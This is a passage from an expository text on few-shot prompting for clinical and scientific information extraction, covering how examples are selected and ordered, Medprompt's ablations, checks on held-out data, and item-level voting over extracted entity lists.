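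Adding examples can also make extraction much less accurate. Fang, Holgate and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting epilepsy‐related information from unstructured clinic letters using large language models*, used complete letters as examples. Llama 2 13B's F1 for identifying the type of epilepsy fell from 0.80 without examples to 0.15 with one and 0.18 with four. The drop was smaller for Mixtral, another open model, in identifying the patient's current drugs, where F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.81 with one example and 0.90 with four.

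Fang and colleagues suggest that such a complex task needs many examples, which would overload the model. But adding one letter did as much harm as adding four, so length can't be the whole explanation. Llama 2 may have confused the example patient with the patient it was asked about. Fang and colleagues tested examples only with the model and method that had scored best without them on the same letters. That choice favours the zero-shot scores a little, but can't explain a loss of over 60 points.

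### Choosing the examples

The simplest method is to draw some labelled texts at random and use the same ones for every input. Only the examples in the prompt need to be labelled. Hiltmann and colleagues did this with short excerpts and made sure the full set of 32 covered the three entity types equally. A random draw can still miss a rare type or a borderline case, especially with only two or three texts.

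Retrieval picks new examples for each input by searching a labelled collection for similar texts. The standard way to search by word overlap is BM25, a formula from search engines. It scores each candidate example by adding up a term for every word w that the candidate shares with the new text:

score = sum of rarity(w) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the candidate, L is the candidate's length and A is the average length in the collection. The constants k and b control how much repetition and length affect the score. Rare words count for more, so for the input *Rash after starting amoxicillin*, a labelled sentence with *rash* and *amoxicillin* will score higher than one that shares only *after* and *starting*.

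Word overlap misses paraphrases, such as *hives* for *rash*. Dey and colleagues therefore used embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and picked the posts whose embeddings were closest to that of the new post. Medprompt, a longer procedure for medical questions, uses a similar search to find its nearest-neighbour examples.

For relation extraction, an example on the same topic as the input may not show the same relation. *She began metformin in May* resembles the input *Metformin, which she began in May, caused a rash*, but it doesn't mention a side effect. *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco, 2026) describes a system that searches by sentence structure instead. It analyses the grammar of a sentence and keeps only the shortest path between the two entities. In the rash sentence, this path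 runs through *caused* and leaves out the clause about May. The system then looks for sentences whose paths have a similar meaning, such as *Penicillin triggered hives*.

They tested this on a hard version of the relation benchmark TACRED, in which each relation has only one labelled example and 97% of the test pairs have none of the candidate relations. They got more examples by having a model write them or by searching 2.3 million unlabelled web sentences. The table shows F1 out of 100 for two sizes of Qwen3 with four extra examples per relation.

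| Source of the four extra examples | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| none, only the labelled example | 22.0 | 35.4 |
| paraphrases of the labelled example | 13.5 | 31.2 |
| new examples written by the model | 25.4 | 38.7 |
| web sentences with similar embeddings | 18.9 | 33.4 |
| web sentences with similar structure | 23.6 | 35.8 |
| mix of model-written and similar structure | 26.6 | 39.4 |

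The paraphrases did the most harm, cutting the smaller model's recall from 17.8 to 8.6, probably because five nearly identical examples made the relation look narrower than it is. Embedding search also made both models worse, since it often returned sentences on the same topic that did not express the relation. Structure helped, but by itself it added only 1.6 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger one.

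Most of the benefit came from the model-written examples. Adding sentences with similar structure raised the score by about another point. The smaller model's best result, 27.6, used nine extra examples chosen for variety, but the 14B model did worse with nine than with four. Gemma 3 12B gained nothing from any of the methods. Chakma and colleagues conclude that a good set of examples stays close to the labelled example but varies the wording, which a prompt writer can do without grammar software.

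### Examples of mistakes, and the order of examples

An example can also show an error next to its correction, which is useful for borderline cases because it shows the model which plausible answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested such contrastive examples on CrossNER, a benchmark with separate entity types for artificial intelligence, literature, music, politics and science. CrossNER labels *regression analysis* a "task" but *data-mining* a "field". In the published cases, the model labelled *regression analysis* a "field" and *data-mining* a "task".

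To find suitable errors, the researchers took 100 labelled sentences, set five aside and had the model label the other 95. From the results they picked six sentences that the model had mislabelled (two with an invented entity, two with a missing one and two with a wrong type) and four that it had labelled correctly. They paired each answer with its corrected version and put all ten pairs into a second prompt, in which the model reviewed its first answer. The correct ones show the model that an answer may need no change. When the researchers had asked it to check for errors without giving it examples, it deleted valid entities and recall dropped.

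With 100 ordinary examples in the first prompt, the average F1 was 79.4. Reviewing the answers with the ten contrastive examples raised it to 80.5. Using three separate reviews, one for each kind of error, reached 81.9. These gains come from the extra passes as well as the examples, and Zhang and colleagues did not test contrastive examples within a single prompt.

The order of the examples can matter too. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which order substantially affected few-shot performance. Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders and ten in more than three million, so testing every order soon becomes impractical. In one procedure, Zhang and colleagues use the effect of order by shuffling the examples to get three answers for the same sentence, then combining them by voting.

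None of the extraction studies in this section compared different example orders with everything else held fixed, so it is unclear how much order affects extraction. Since each study reports results for only one order or a few, some of the small differences between three and five examples could be due to order. Anyone comparing prompts can easily check this by running the few-shot prompt with two or three different orders.

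### From five examples to five hundred

The largest extraction experiment on the number of examples is also by Zhang and colleagues. They used four collections with labelled entities: news (CoNLL-2003, 4 entity types), restaurant reviews (8 types), film reviews (12 types) and social media posts (6 types). For each, they raised the number of examples in steps from zero to 500. One series used a fixed random set, and another used BM25 to retrieve the closest training sentences for each input. They scored the answers by exact match and compared them with a BERT model fine-tuned on the whole training set. They describe seven models and give full scores for six, of which GPT-4o is typical of the larger ones:

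| Text (training sentences) | Fine-tuned BERT | No examples | 5 random | 5 retrieved | 100 random | 100 retrieved | 500 random | 500 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (14,041) | 87.9 | 67.5 | 76.3 | 78.0 | 87.4 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 91.1 |
| Restaurants (7,660) | 78.8 | 58.1 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 72.3 | 76.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 |
| Films (7,816) | 61.2 | 59.3 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.9 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.9 |
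| Social media (1,000) | 50.3 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 55.3 | 54.8 | 56.4 | 57.5 | 59.2 |

With retrieved examples, GPT-4o made most of its gain within the first 100 and improved by only 1 to 3 points after that. Scores with randomly chosen examples rose more slowly, but by 500 examples they trailed by only 0.2 to 2.3 points. On three of the four collections, five retrieved sentences worked about as well as 100 random ones.

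That comparison makes retrieval look better than it is, because the five sentences came from the full training set. For restaurants, that set has 7,660 labelled sentences, so retrieval needs as much labelled data as fine-tuning BERT, however short the prompt. The random series needs labels only for the sentences in the prompt, so it is the better guide for a hospital or a research team with few labels. With 500 random examples, GPT-4o matched or beat the BERT model on all four collections. Those 500 sentences are about a fifteenth of the training set for restaurants but half of it for social media, where the saving is therefore smaller.

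The other large models did much the same, except that Llama 3.1 70B stayed below BERT on restaurants. The two smallest, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored below BERT on everything but films. On social media, they scored about 35 even with 500 examples, compared with 50 for BERT.

The claim that prompting matches fine-tuning calls for caution, partly because this BERT baseline is low. It scores 87.9 on the news collection, whereas the plain BERT tagger in the comparison by Zhan and colleagues reaches 91.7. GPT-4o with 500 random examples would be 3 points behind that tagger instead of 1 point ahead, and the best published system scores 94.3.

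The test also seems to have been small. Nearly all the published recall figures for the three strongest models on news are whole multiples of 1/462, so these models were probably scored on a sample of 462 entities, far fewer than the full test set of 3,453 sentences must contain. With 462 entities, a recall of 90% has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way. That makes the comparison with BERT uncertain, but it can't explain a rise of 21 points.

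In October 2026, Krazius and colleagues tested similar numbers of examples on tasks outside extraction and found much smaller gains. They gave GPT-4o-mini 200 questions from each of six benchmarks, covering school mathematics, logical fallacies, following directions, reading comprehension, social common sense and fact checking. Average accuracy was 74.5% without examples, and 76.9%, 77.8% and 76.9% with fixed sets of 100, 200 and 300 examples. When they instead retrieved five examples for each question, accuracy rose from 75.8% with a collection of 100 labelled examples to 78.3% with a collection of 300.

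The averages hide large differences between the benchmarks. The best set-up, retrieval from 300 examples, raised the mathematics score from 54.5% to 66.0%, but reading comprehension scored highest, at 90.0%, with no examples. Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best and second-best methods on any benchmark they could test, but they did not test the best method against zero-shot prompting.

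The outputs in these benchmarks are short answers such as "true", "false" or a letter. The model has no spans to mark and hardly any annotation conventions to learn, so hundreds of examples add little to what the question already makes clear. It is therefore unsurprising that the curve is flatter than in entity recognition. In both experiments, though, a few well-matched examples can replace a long fixed list, provided that someone has labelled a large collection to choose from.

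### Why a few examples often seem to do nothing

Zhang and colleagues found that performance rose steadily as they added examples, while several of the smaller studies found almost no gain. Model strength alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because GPT-4o's results also varied. It gained nothing from one to eight examples on the Berlin travel guide and about 4 points from three on the Reddit posts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment it gained 4 to 9 points from five random examples and 10 to 21 from 500. How much examples help a given model evidently depends on the task and the rest of the prompt.

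A model's strength does affect its final score. On news, 500 random examples raised Qwen2.5 7B from 42.9 to 80.9, a much larger gain than GPT-4o's, but it still finished 8 points below GPT-4o. Very weak models may not be able to use examples at all, as Llama 2's collapse on the epilepsy letters suggests. Among stronger models, GPT-5 filled in most of the lymphedema fields correctly without examples, and some reasoning models do worse with them.

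Noise is a better explanation for some of the flat results. A test on 25 pages or 278 posts can't reliably detect a gain of 2 or 3 points, so these studies could have missed a modest benefit. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the first five examples helped GPT-4o on all four of Zhang and colleagues' collections by more than 32 examples helped on the travel guide.

The starting prompt probably matters more. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues print names the entity types but doesn't define what they include, so the examples have to convey all the conventions, and the first few are bound to help. Hiltmann and colleagues had already written the conventions into their instructions, which left less for examples to add. If they had added examples to the bare prompt that scored 0.81, the score might well have risen from the first examples, but they didn't try this.

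The reverse test, adding full annotation guidelines to Zhang and colleagues' prompt, is also missing. A page of rules could probably produce part of their gain, but it is unlikely to produce all of it, because in the rare-disease study by Xi and colleagues, similar examples still helped GPT-4o when the prompt already had definitions and rules.

The results also differ because of how they were scored. Zhang and colleagues count only exact matches, and examples are good at teaching exact boundaries. The travel guide and the Reddit posts were scored leniently, with credit for overlapping spans, so a model that learned better boundaries would have gained little or nothing. The results on medical jargon fit this explanation well, since the same examples helped under a strict rule but not under a relaxed one. So do the zeolite results, where the examples improved the scores for triggers but slightly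 lowered those for event types.

Examples should help most with unusual schemas, since a model can't guess them. CrossNER allows a rough test of this. In music, which has 13 types and separates bands from musical artists and songs from albums, 100 fixed examples raised F1 from 49.0 to 83.7. In politics, where many types are familiar, such as country and election, they raised it from 72.3 to 83.1. The final scores were within a point of each other, so the gap without examples may have come only from the labels.

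However, examples can help a lot even when the type names are familiar. GPT-4o improved by 21 points on the news collection, which has only four types, as much as it did on the restaurant collection, which has eight. One of the four news types is "miscellaneous", and a model can't tell from general knowledge what belongs in it because its boundaries are arbitrary.

A handful of examples doesn't always help with unusual concepts either. The Reddit posts have an unusual schema, and three to five examples barely helped. A model can learn something from those labels, because a fine-tuned encoder model reached an F1 of 0.61 on them, against 0.44 for GPT-4o with three examples (though the test set is so small that even these intervals overlap). The encoder's score levelled off at about half of the training data, which is several hundred posts. Dey and colleagues stopped at five examples, so we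 don't know whether GPT-4o would have closed the gap with a few hundred.

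## Medprompt and what each of its parts adds

The worked examples so far paired a text with its answer. An example can also include the steps between the two, and a model given such examples will usually write similar steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Medprompt, a procedure that Microsoft researchers published in November 2023, combines chains of thought with retrieved examples and voting.

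In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) designed Medprompt for multiple-choice medical questions and did not test it on extraction. They report that GPT-4, a general model, beat a model that Google had fine-tuned for medicine when prompted with Medprompt. If that result holds up and Medprompt's parts also work without answer options, a hospital may be able to skip fine-tuning for extraction too.

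### The procedure

The main test is MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with four options. An invented example is: *A woman with type 2 diabetes develops severe kidney failure. Which of her drugs should she stop taking? (A) amlodipine (B) insulin (C) linagliptin (D) metformin.* The answer is metformin, which can build up in the body when the kidneys fail.

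Medprompt begins with a preparation phase, which runs once on a training set of questions with known answers:

1. An embedding model turns each training question into an embedding, a list of numbers.
2. GPT-4 reasons about each question and picks an option. It does this several times, with the options in different orders.
3. If GPT-4 picks the right option, the program stores the question, its embedding, the reasoning and the answer. Otherwise it discards that attempt.

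The remaining steps run for every new question:

4. The program embeds the question and retrieves the five stored questions with the most similar embeddings.
5. It writes a prompt with those five questions, their reasoning and their answers, followed by the new question with its options in random order. GPT-4 reasons and picks an option.
6. The program repeats step 5 four more times, shuffling the options each time, and returns the option that GPT-4 picked most often.

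For two embeddings u and v, the similarity in step 4 is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the lists' overall size. A question about diabetes drugs in kidney failure would probably retrieve other questions about drug safety and the kidneys. The vote in step 6 counts options, not letters, so if metformin is option D in one run and option A in another, both picks count for metformin.

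Medprompt uses five calls to GPT-4 to answer a question, while Google's Med-PaLM 2 uses up to 44 calls. Each Medprompt call is long because the prompt contains five examples with reasoning. Preparation also takes at least one call per training question, and MedQA's training set has 10,178 questions.

### What each part adds

Eight months before Medprompt, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 with simple prompts scored 78.9% on MedQA without examples and 81.4% with five random ones. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) then reported 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2. Medprompt raised GPT-4's score to 90.2%, with 47 more correct answers and about 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. Using 20 examples and 11 runs instead of five of each raised the score to 90.6%,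 a gain of about five questions at a much higher cost.

To find out where the gain came from, Nori and colleagues added the parts one at a time. Chains of thought added 3.4 points, examples added 2.2, and voting over shuffled options added another 2.2. They warn that these numbers depend on the order in which they added the parts.

For example, suppose reasoning alone raises a score by 5 points, voting alone raises it by 1, and the two together raise it by 8, because votes are more useful when each run includes its own reasoning. If a researcher adds reasoning first, reasoning gets credit for 5 points and voting for 3. If voting is added first, voting gets 1 point and reasoning gets 7. Shapley values, a method from game theory, settle this by averaging each part's gain over all possible orders, which gives reasoning 6 points and voting 2. Nori and colleagues left this calculation to future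 work because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts, but three parts have only eight combinations.

The three gains add up to 7.8 points, but Medprompt scored 11.3 points above the earlier zero-shot result. The remaining 3.5 points must come from something else, perhaps the wording of the prompts. In another of the paper's tests, GPT-4 scored 86.9% without voting, using five fixed examples that included its own reasoning. Retrieval and voting together therefore added only 3.3 points. If voting accounts for 2.2 of those, choosing the nearest examples instead of fixed ones added about one point.

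The 86.9% also matters for anyone with few labels, because it matched Med-PaLM 2 with five labelled examples and one call per question.

Bayarri-Planas, Gururajan and Garcia-Gasulla (2024), in *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval*, tested the same parts on a much weaker model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned for healthcare. The table shows the model's average accuracy over MedQA and three other sets of medical questions as they added each part.

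| Set-up | Average accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| direct answer, no examples | 65.4 | |
| with a chain of thought | 64.4 | −1.1 |
| with a vote over five chains | 65.7 | +1.4 |
| with shuffled options | 67.0 | +1.3 |
| with five retrieved examples | 68.3 | +1.3 |
| with a larger set of examples and reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 71.9 | +3.6 |

Voting and shuffling together added 2.7 points, close to the 2.2 that Nori and colleagues found. Retrieved examples added about 4.5 points on MedQA and almost nothing on the other three sets. Reasoning made the model slightly worse when it had no examples. Reasoning helped most when the examples came from a larger collection and DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had written their reasoning. Part of that gain comes from the size of the collection, since the same collection added 2.5 points when a 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote the reasoning.

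The choice of embedding model made little difference. A medical model with 109 million parameters retrieved examples about as well as a general one with 7 billion.

### Reasoning that the model writes itself

Before Medprompt, experts usually wrote the reasoning in the examples, as clinicians did for Google's Med-PaLM 2. When Nori and colleagues replaced the model's self-written examples with the clinicians' examples in the set-up that scored 86.9%, the score fell to 83.8%, a difference of about 39 questions.

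GPT-4's explanations were longer than the clinicians' and went through the steps in more detail. Nori and colleagues suggest that they may also suit the model better, or that the clinicians' reasoning contains assumptions that don't fit every question. The experiment can't show which of these differences explains the result, and a clinician who wrote at the same length might have done as well.

The idea is older than Medprompt. *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (2022) describes an experiment that sampled 1,024 chains of thought for each example and kept only those that ended in the right answer. Prompts with these chains often did better than prompts with human-written ones.

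The reasoning and the examples seem to depend on each other. When Nori, King and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think step by step without showing it how, its scores on official sample questions did not improve. Replacing random examples with clinician-picked ones that included no reasoning changed its scores by a point or less in either direction.

The weak spot is the filter in step 3, which checks the answer but not the reasoning. With four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time. GPT-4 gets about 81% of MedQA questions right with a simple prompt. If it guessed at random on every question it couldn't answer, it would be able to answer about 75% and would guess another 6% correctly. About one in 13 of the stored chains would then have reached the right answer by luck. This estimate is rough, because real guesses are better than random and GPT-4 may also reach a right answer by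 partly wrong reasoning.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a further problem in *From Observation to Intervention*. A model may settle on an answer from memory or a shortcut and then write a plausible justification that has little to do with how it found the answer. They tested self-written examples on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. With the usual filter, replacing human-written examples with self-written ones raised Llama's accuracy on school mathematics from 79.0% to 81.9%, but lowered it on questions about dates from 73.2% to 53.6%.

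Some of that drop probably occurred because the self-written examples for the date questions came from a reading comprehension set about historical events. A stricter filter recovered part of the loss. Ye and colleagues had a model turn each chain into a short program, ran it with the values from three similar questions, and kept the chain only if the program usually answered those correctly too. This filter kept 52% of Llama's mathematics examples, compared with 86% for the usual filter, and gave better results on all nine benchmarks with both models. Llama's score on the date questions rose to 62.8%, still well below its score with human-written examples.

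### Shuffling the options

Language models tend to favour certain positions in a list of options, whatever the options are. Suppose GPT-4 gives linagliptin and metformin similar probabilities in the question above, with a bias towards whichever is listed first. With a fixed order, linagliptin has that advantage in all five runs. If the program shuffles the options, each drug comes before the other about half the time, and a slight preference for metformin on medical grounds can decide the vote.

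Nori and colleagues report that this bias is milder in GPT-4 than in other models. It can be severe in small models. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma, Google's medical model, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA). When the order of the options changed, the 4-billion-parameter version changed its answer 59.1% of the time. In one example, it answered "B" both before and after the shuffle, although B had become a different option.

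Voting over four orders scored 49.0% on a sample of 1,000 questions, about 4 points above the 45.1% average for a single shuffled order. With one call on the full set in its original order, the model scored 47.6%, so voting may add only a point or so in practice.

The other parts of Medprompt hurt MedGemma's accuracy. Asking for a chain of thought lowered it from 47.6% to 41.9%, and three worked examples without reasoning lowered it to 35.7%. Sadanandan and Behzadan limited every output to 256 tokens and counted unreadable answers as wrong, so some chains may have been cut off before reaching an answer. The best method scored 51.8% by choosing whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, without having it write an answer. This works only because there are four possible answers and each is a single letter.

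### Checking a prompt on held-out questions

A prompt can overfit even though prompting doesn't change the model's weights. Someone who rewrites a prompt fifty times and keeps the version with the best test score has fitted it to those test questions, including their quirks. In the extreme case, the prompt could list the test questions with their answers.

To guard against this, Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each of their nine datasets before they began and did not look at it until the prompt was final. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on these held-out questions and 90.6% on the others, so there is no sign of overfitting. The small difference is probably chance, because some of the sets are very small. The held-out part of the medical genetics set has only 20 questions, each worth 5 percentage points.

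The check can't show whether GPT-4 saw the questions during its original training, because that would raise the scores on both parts equally. Nori, King and colleagues had looked for such leaks by having GPT-4 complete questions from memory. They found no evidence of leaks in official exam questions, but note that this method can miss them. Google could search its own training text, and found 0.9% of the MedQA questions there but 48% of the medical genetics questions. Singhal and colleagues found only small differences in accuracy between questions with and without such overlap, and on most datasets too few questions overlapped to tell.

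Nori and colleagues also tried Medprompt, unchanged, on eight exams they had not used to design it. Two were nursing exams, and the others covered electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law and psychology. The average gain over a zero-shot prompt was 7.3 points, compared with 7.1 on the medical sets. So nothing in the procedure is specific to medicine, but all of these exams are multiple-choice.

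### Whether prompting beat specialist training

Nori and colleagues report that Medprompt gave the best results on all nine medical datasets. The table compares it with GPT-4 using five random examples and with the best published score of Med-PaLM 2. The last column gives Medprompt's lead over Med-PaLM 2 as a number of questions.

| Dataset (questions) | GPT-4, 5 examples | Med-PaLM 2, best | GPT-4, Medprompt | Lead in questions |
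|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (1,273) | 81.4 | 86.5 | 90.2 | 47 |
| MedMCQA (4,183) | 72.4 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 284 |
| PubMedQA (500) | 75.2 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 1 |
| Clinical knowledge (265) | 86.4 | 88.7 | 95.8 | 19 |
| Medical genetics (100) | 92.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 6 |
| Anatomy (135) | 80.0 | 84.4 | 89.6 | 7 |
| Professional medicine (272) | 93.8 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 0 |
| College biology (144) | 95.1 | 95.8 | 97.9 | 3 |
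| College medicine (173) | 76.9 | 83.2 | 89.0 | 10 |

The leads on MedQA and MedMCQA are too large to be due to chance. The lead on PubMedQA, which asks yes-no-maybe questions about research abstracts, comes from a single question. Singhal and colleagues had already warned that this set is small and that most of the remaining errors seem to come from doubtful labels. Humans score only 78.0% on it. The two systems are tied on professional medicine.

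The comparison favours Med-PaLM 2 in one respect, because Google reported the best of several prompting methods for each dataset, while Medprompt used one method throughout. Med-PaLM 2's 86.5% on MedQA comes from a version fine-tuned only on that dataset, and the general version scored 85.4%.

The bigger problem is that the two systems start from different models. Google fine-tuned PaLM 2, while Microsoft prompted GPT-4. Nori, King and colleagues had access to a version of GPT-4 from before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and refuse unsafe requests. With five random examples and no other help, that version scored 86.1% on MedQA, five questions short of Med-PaLM 2's best score. Even after fine-tuning, Med-PaLM 2 scored only 79.7% with five plain examples, less than the public GPT-4.

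Med-PaLM 2 also relied on prompting. Chains of thought with voting over 11 runs raised its score from 79.7% to 83.7%. A longer method, in which the model is given its own 11 attempts and generates 33 refined answers for a final vote, raised it to 85.4%. So the experiment compares a strong model with a good prompt to a weaker one with both fine-tuning and a good prompt, and shows that fine-tuning did not make up for the difference between the models. To compare fine-tuning with prompting, someone would have to try both on the same model. Nori and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-4, and they suggest that the two approaches might work well together.

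Medprompt still needs labelled data. It does not need experts to write reasoning, but it picks its examples from a training set with known answers, much like the data Google used for fine-tuning.

### Later tests on clinical cases

Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested Medprompt on tasks closer to clinical work than exam questions, which have one right answer and include everything needed to find it. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B 36 patient cases from a medical manual and had them choose possible diagnoses, urgent first steps, tests and treatments from lists where several choices could be right.

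Medprompt helped most with choosing tests, the hardest task for the models. GPT-4o's score rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, Llama's rose by 17.9 points and Gemini's by 13.5. But GPT-4o's score on possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0%, and treatment scores fell for most of the models. Chai and Zomorrodi suspect that the long prompt distracted the models from the patient's details.

Few of these differences are statistically significant. The score is also a form of recall, so a prompt that makes a model more selective lowers the score even if the remaining choices are better. Nearest-neighbour examples did not consistently beat random ones, but the examples came from only about 30% of the cases, at most 11 or so, so the five nearest can't have been very similar to the case being tested.

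*From Medprompt to o1*, a 2024 follow-up, found that worked examples gave mixed results with o1-preview, a newer model that reasons at length without being told to.

### Which parts carry over to extraction

Retrieval carries over to extraction, with labelled notes in place of exam questions, and may help more there. In the entity recognition tests by Zhang and colleagues, five retrieved sentences beat five random ones by 2 to 6 points for GPT-4o, while retrieval added roughly one point on MedQA. A similar sentence often has the same kind of entity with the same boundaries, whereas a similar exam question may test a different fact.

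For relations, the search works better if it matches sentences by how their two entities are connected. In *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text*, Aidynkyzy, Dikenelli and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on sentences marked with their entities and relation labels, so that sentences with similar relations end up close together. The data were 1,500 training and 500 test examples from hospital records, in English and in Turkish translation. With examples from this search, Gemini 1.5 Flash reached a micro-F1 of 0.906 in English, higher than with any other way of choosing examples and higher than the fine-tuned models. However, 1,500 examples is a small training set for fine-tuning.

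Their best result, 0.918, came from combining the same search with a structured reasoning prompt, but it used a different model, DeepSeek-V3, so the extra 1.2 points can't be credited to the reasoning alone. They also review an earlier study on records from the same source, in which a reasoning prompt without examples did not beat a standard prompt. With five random examples that included reasoning, GPT-4 rose from 0.88 to 0.92 and GPT-3.5 from 0.68 to 0.84. Similarly, on exam questions, instructions to reason did little until the prompt showed the model how.

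The reasoning a model writes for an example could also include a rule that isn't clear from the example alone. For the earlier note *Mild nausea after lunch*, the reasoning could include "*mild* describes severity, so it is not part of the span".

The filter needs more care when the answer is a list of spans, because a model is unlikely to get the whole list right, even though lucky guesses are also unlikely. If a model gets each entity right 80% of the time, independently, it will get all ten entities in a note right only 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time. A strict filter would discard most notes and keep mainly short, easy ones. It would also discard the cases where the model and the annotators disagree, which best show the annotators' conventions. Zhang and colleagues deliberately put such mistakes into their contrastive examples.

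An alternative is to give the model the right answer and ask it to explain it. *GPT-RE* (2023), a system for relation extraction with GPT-3, asks which clues in the sentence point to the labelled relation and adds the reply to the example. This keeps every labelled example available, including the hard ones, but the model may invent a reason for the label. Shown that the span is *nausea*, it might explain that spans are always one word long, and a prompt with that rule would cut *chronic kidney disease* short. Someone should read the explanations before they go into a prompt, which takes a few minutes for a fixed set of ten or twenty examples but isn't practical for thousands of examples in a retrieval collection.

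Option shuffling has no direct counterpart in span extraction, because a model that copies spans out of a note has no options to choose from. Where a schema has a fixed list, such as relation labels or reasons for admission, a program could shuffle the list between runs. Otherwise, the closest substitute is to shuffle the examples, as Zhang and colleagues did. The vote also needs new rules, because two runs can return different numbers of entities with different boundaries.

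The lack of answer options may also make the task harder. Bayarri-Planas and colleagues rewrote the MedQA questions so that models had to answer in their own words, and had DeepSeek-R1 judge the answers. Accuracy fell from 79.7% to 60.5% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 63.7% to 33.9% for the 8B version. They used plain prompts, so the test doesn't show whether Medprompt would still improve accuracy without the options. Nori and colleagues suggest replacing the vote with the answer closest in meaning to all the others, but they did not try it.

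The held-out check works the same way for extraction as for exams, and prompt writers arguably need it more for extraction, because they so often write rules in response to errors they have seen. A hospital with 200 labelled notes could set 40 aside before anyone writes the first rule, then score the final prompt on them once. With ten entities per note and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error would be at least 4 points either way, which is small enough to reveal a badly overfitted prompt but too large to choose between two good ones.

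## Voting, checking and debate in extraction

Majority voting works in Medprompt because every run picks one of four options, but five runs of an extraction prompt can return five different lists, each with one vote. According to *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025), majority voting assumes simple outputs such as a label or a number, so for extraction a program has to count votes for individual items in the lists. Other methods use the extra calls to check a first answer, split up the task, or have copies of a model debate a label. Most of them multiply the cost of processing each document, so the gain has to be judged against the number of calls.

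### Counting votes item by item

To extract data from materials science papers, Khalighinejad, Circi and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Polymer Nanocomposite Samples from Full-Length Documents*, run one prompt several times at a temperature of 0.7 so that the outputs differ. They then count how many runs contain each item and drop items whose count falls below a threshold.

Suppose a clinical note has six true entities and five runs produce these votes:

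| Extracted item | Votes | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| metformin | 5 | yes |
| rash | 5 | yes |
| type 2 diabetes (the mother's) | 5 | no |
| nausea | 4 | yes |
| ibuprofen | 3 | yes |
| asthma (ruled out in the note) | 3 | no |
| insomnia | 2 | yes |
| penicillin (never taken) | 2 | no |
| eczema | 1 | yes |

The threshold then decides the balance between precision and recall:

| Votes needed | Items kept | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
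|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The five runs returned 30 items, 20 of them correct, so an average run has an F1 of about 0.67. Making four more calls raises F1 by about 5 points if we keep items returned by at least two runs, but doesn't raise it at the majority threshold of three. Keeping every item gives the highest F1 here, 0.80, because the five runs produced only three different wrong items. A threshold of four lowers F1, but it may still suit a database in which a false entry does more harm than a missing one.

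The program also needs a rule for whether two runs have found the same item. If three runs return *headache* and two return *severe headache*, a threshold of four votes drops the headache, and a threshold of two records it twice.

*ReverseNER* (2024) scores whole lists instead. An entity's score is the number of runs that found it, and a run's score is the average of its entities' scores, so entities that few runs found lower a list's rank. This keeps each list intact but favours short ones. In this example, a run that returned only metformin and rash would get a perfect score despite missing four true entities.

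### Where voting stops helping

The mother's diabetes survives every threshold because the model makes that mistake every time. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, work out when this happens. They sort the answers to a question into the right one, the most tempting wrong one, and all other wrong ones. If δ measures how tempting the wrong answer is and η how often the model scatters over the others, then one run gives

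right answer: (1 − η)(1 − δ)
tempting wrong answer: (1 − η) × δ
other wrong answers: η

With δ = 0.4 and η = 0.5, a single run gives the right answer 30% of the time, the tempting wrong answer 20% of the time, and scattered other answers the remaining 50%. A vote over very many runs will still nearly always pick the right answer, because it gets the most votes. With δ = 0.6, the right answer's share falls to 20% and the tempting wrong answer's share rises to 30%, so the same vote is nearly always wrong.

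Wrong answers for a form field such as a dose can differ from run to run, but whether to keep an item in a list is a yes-or-no question, so every wrong answer is the same. If the model wrongly includes the mother's diabetes in 70% of independent runs, at least three of five runs will include it 84% of the time, so a majority vote makes the error more common.

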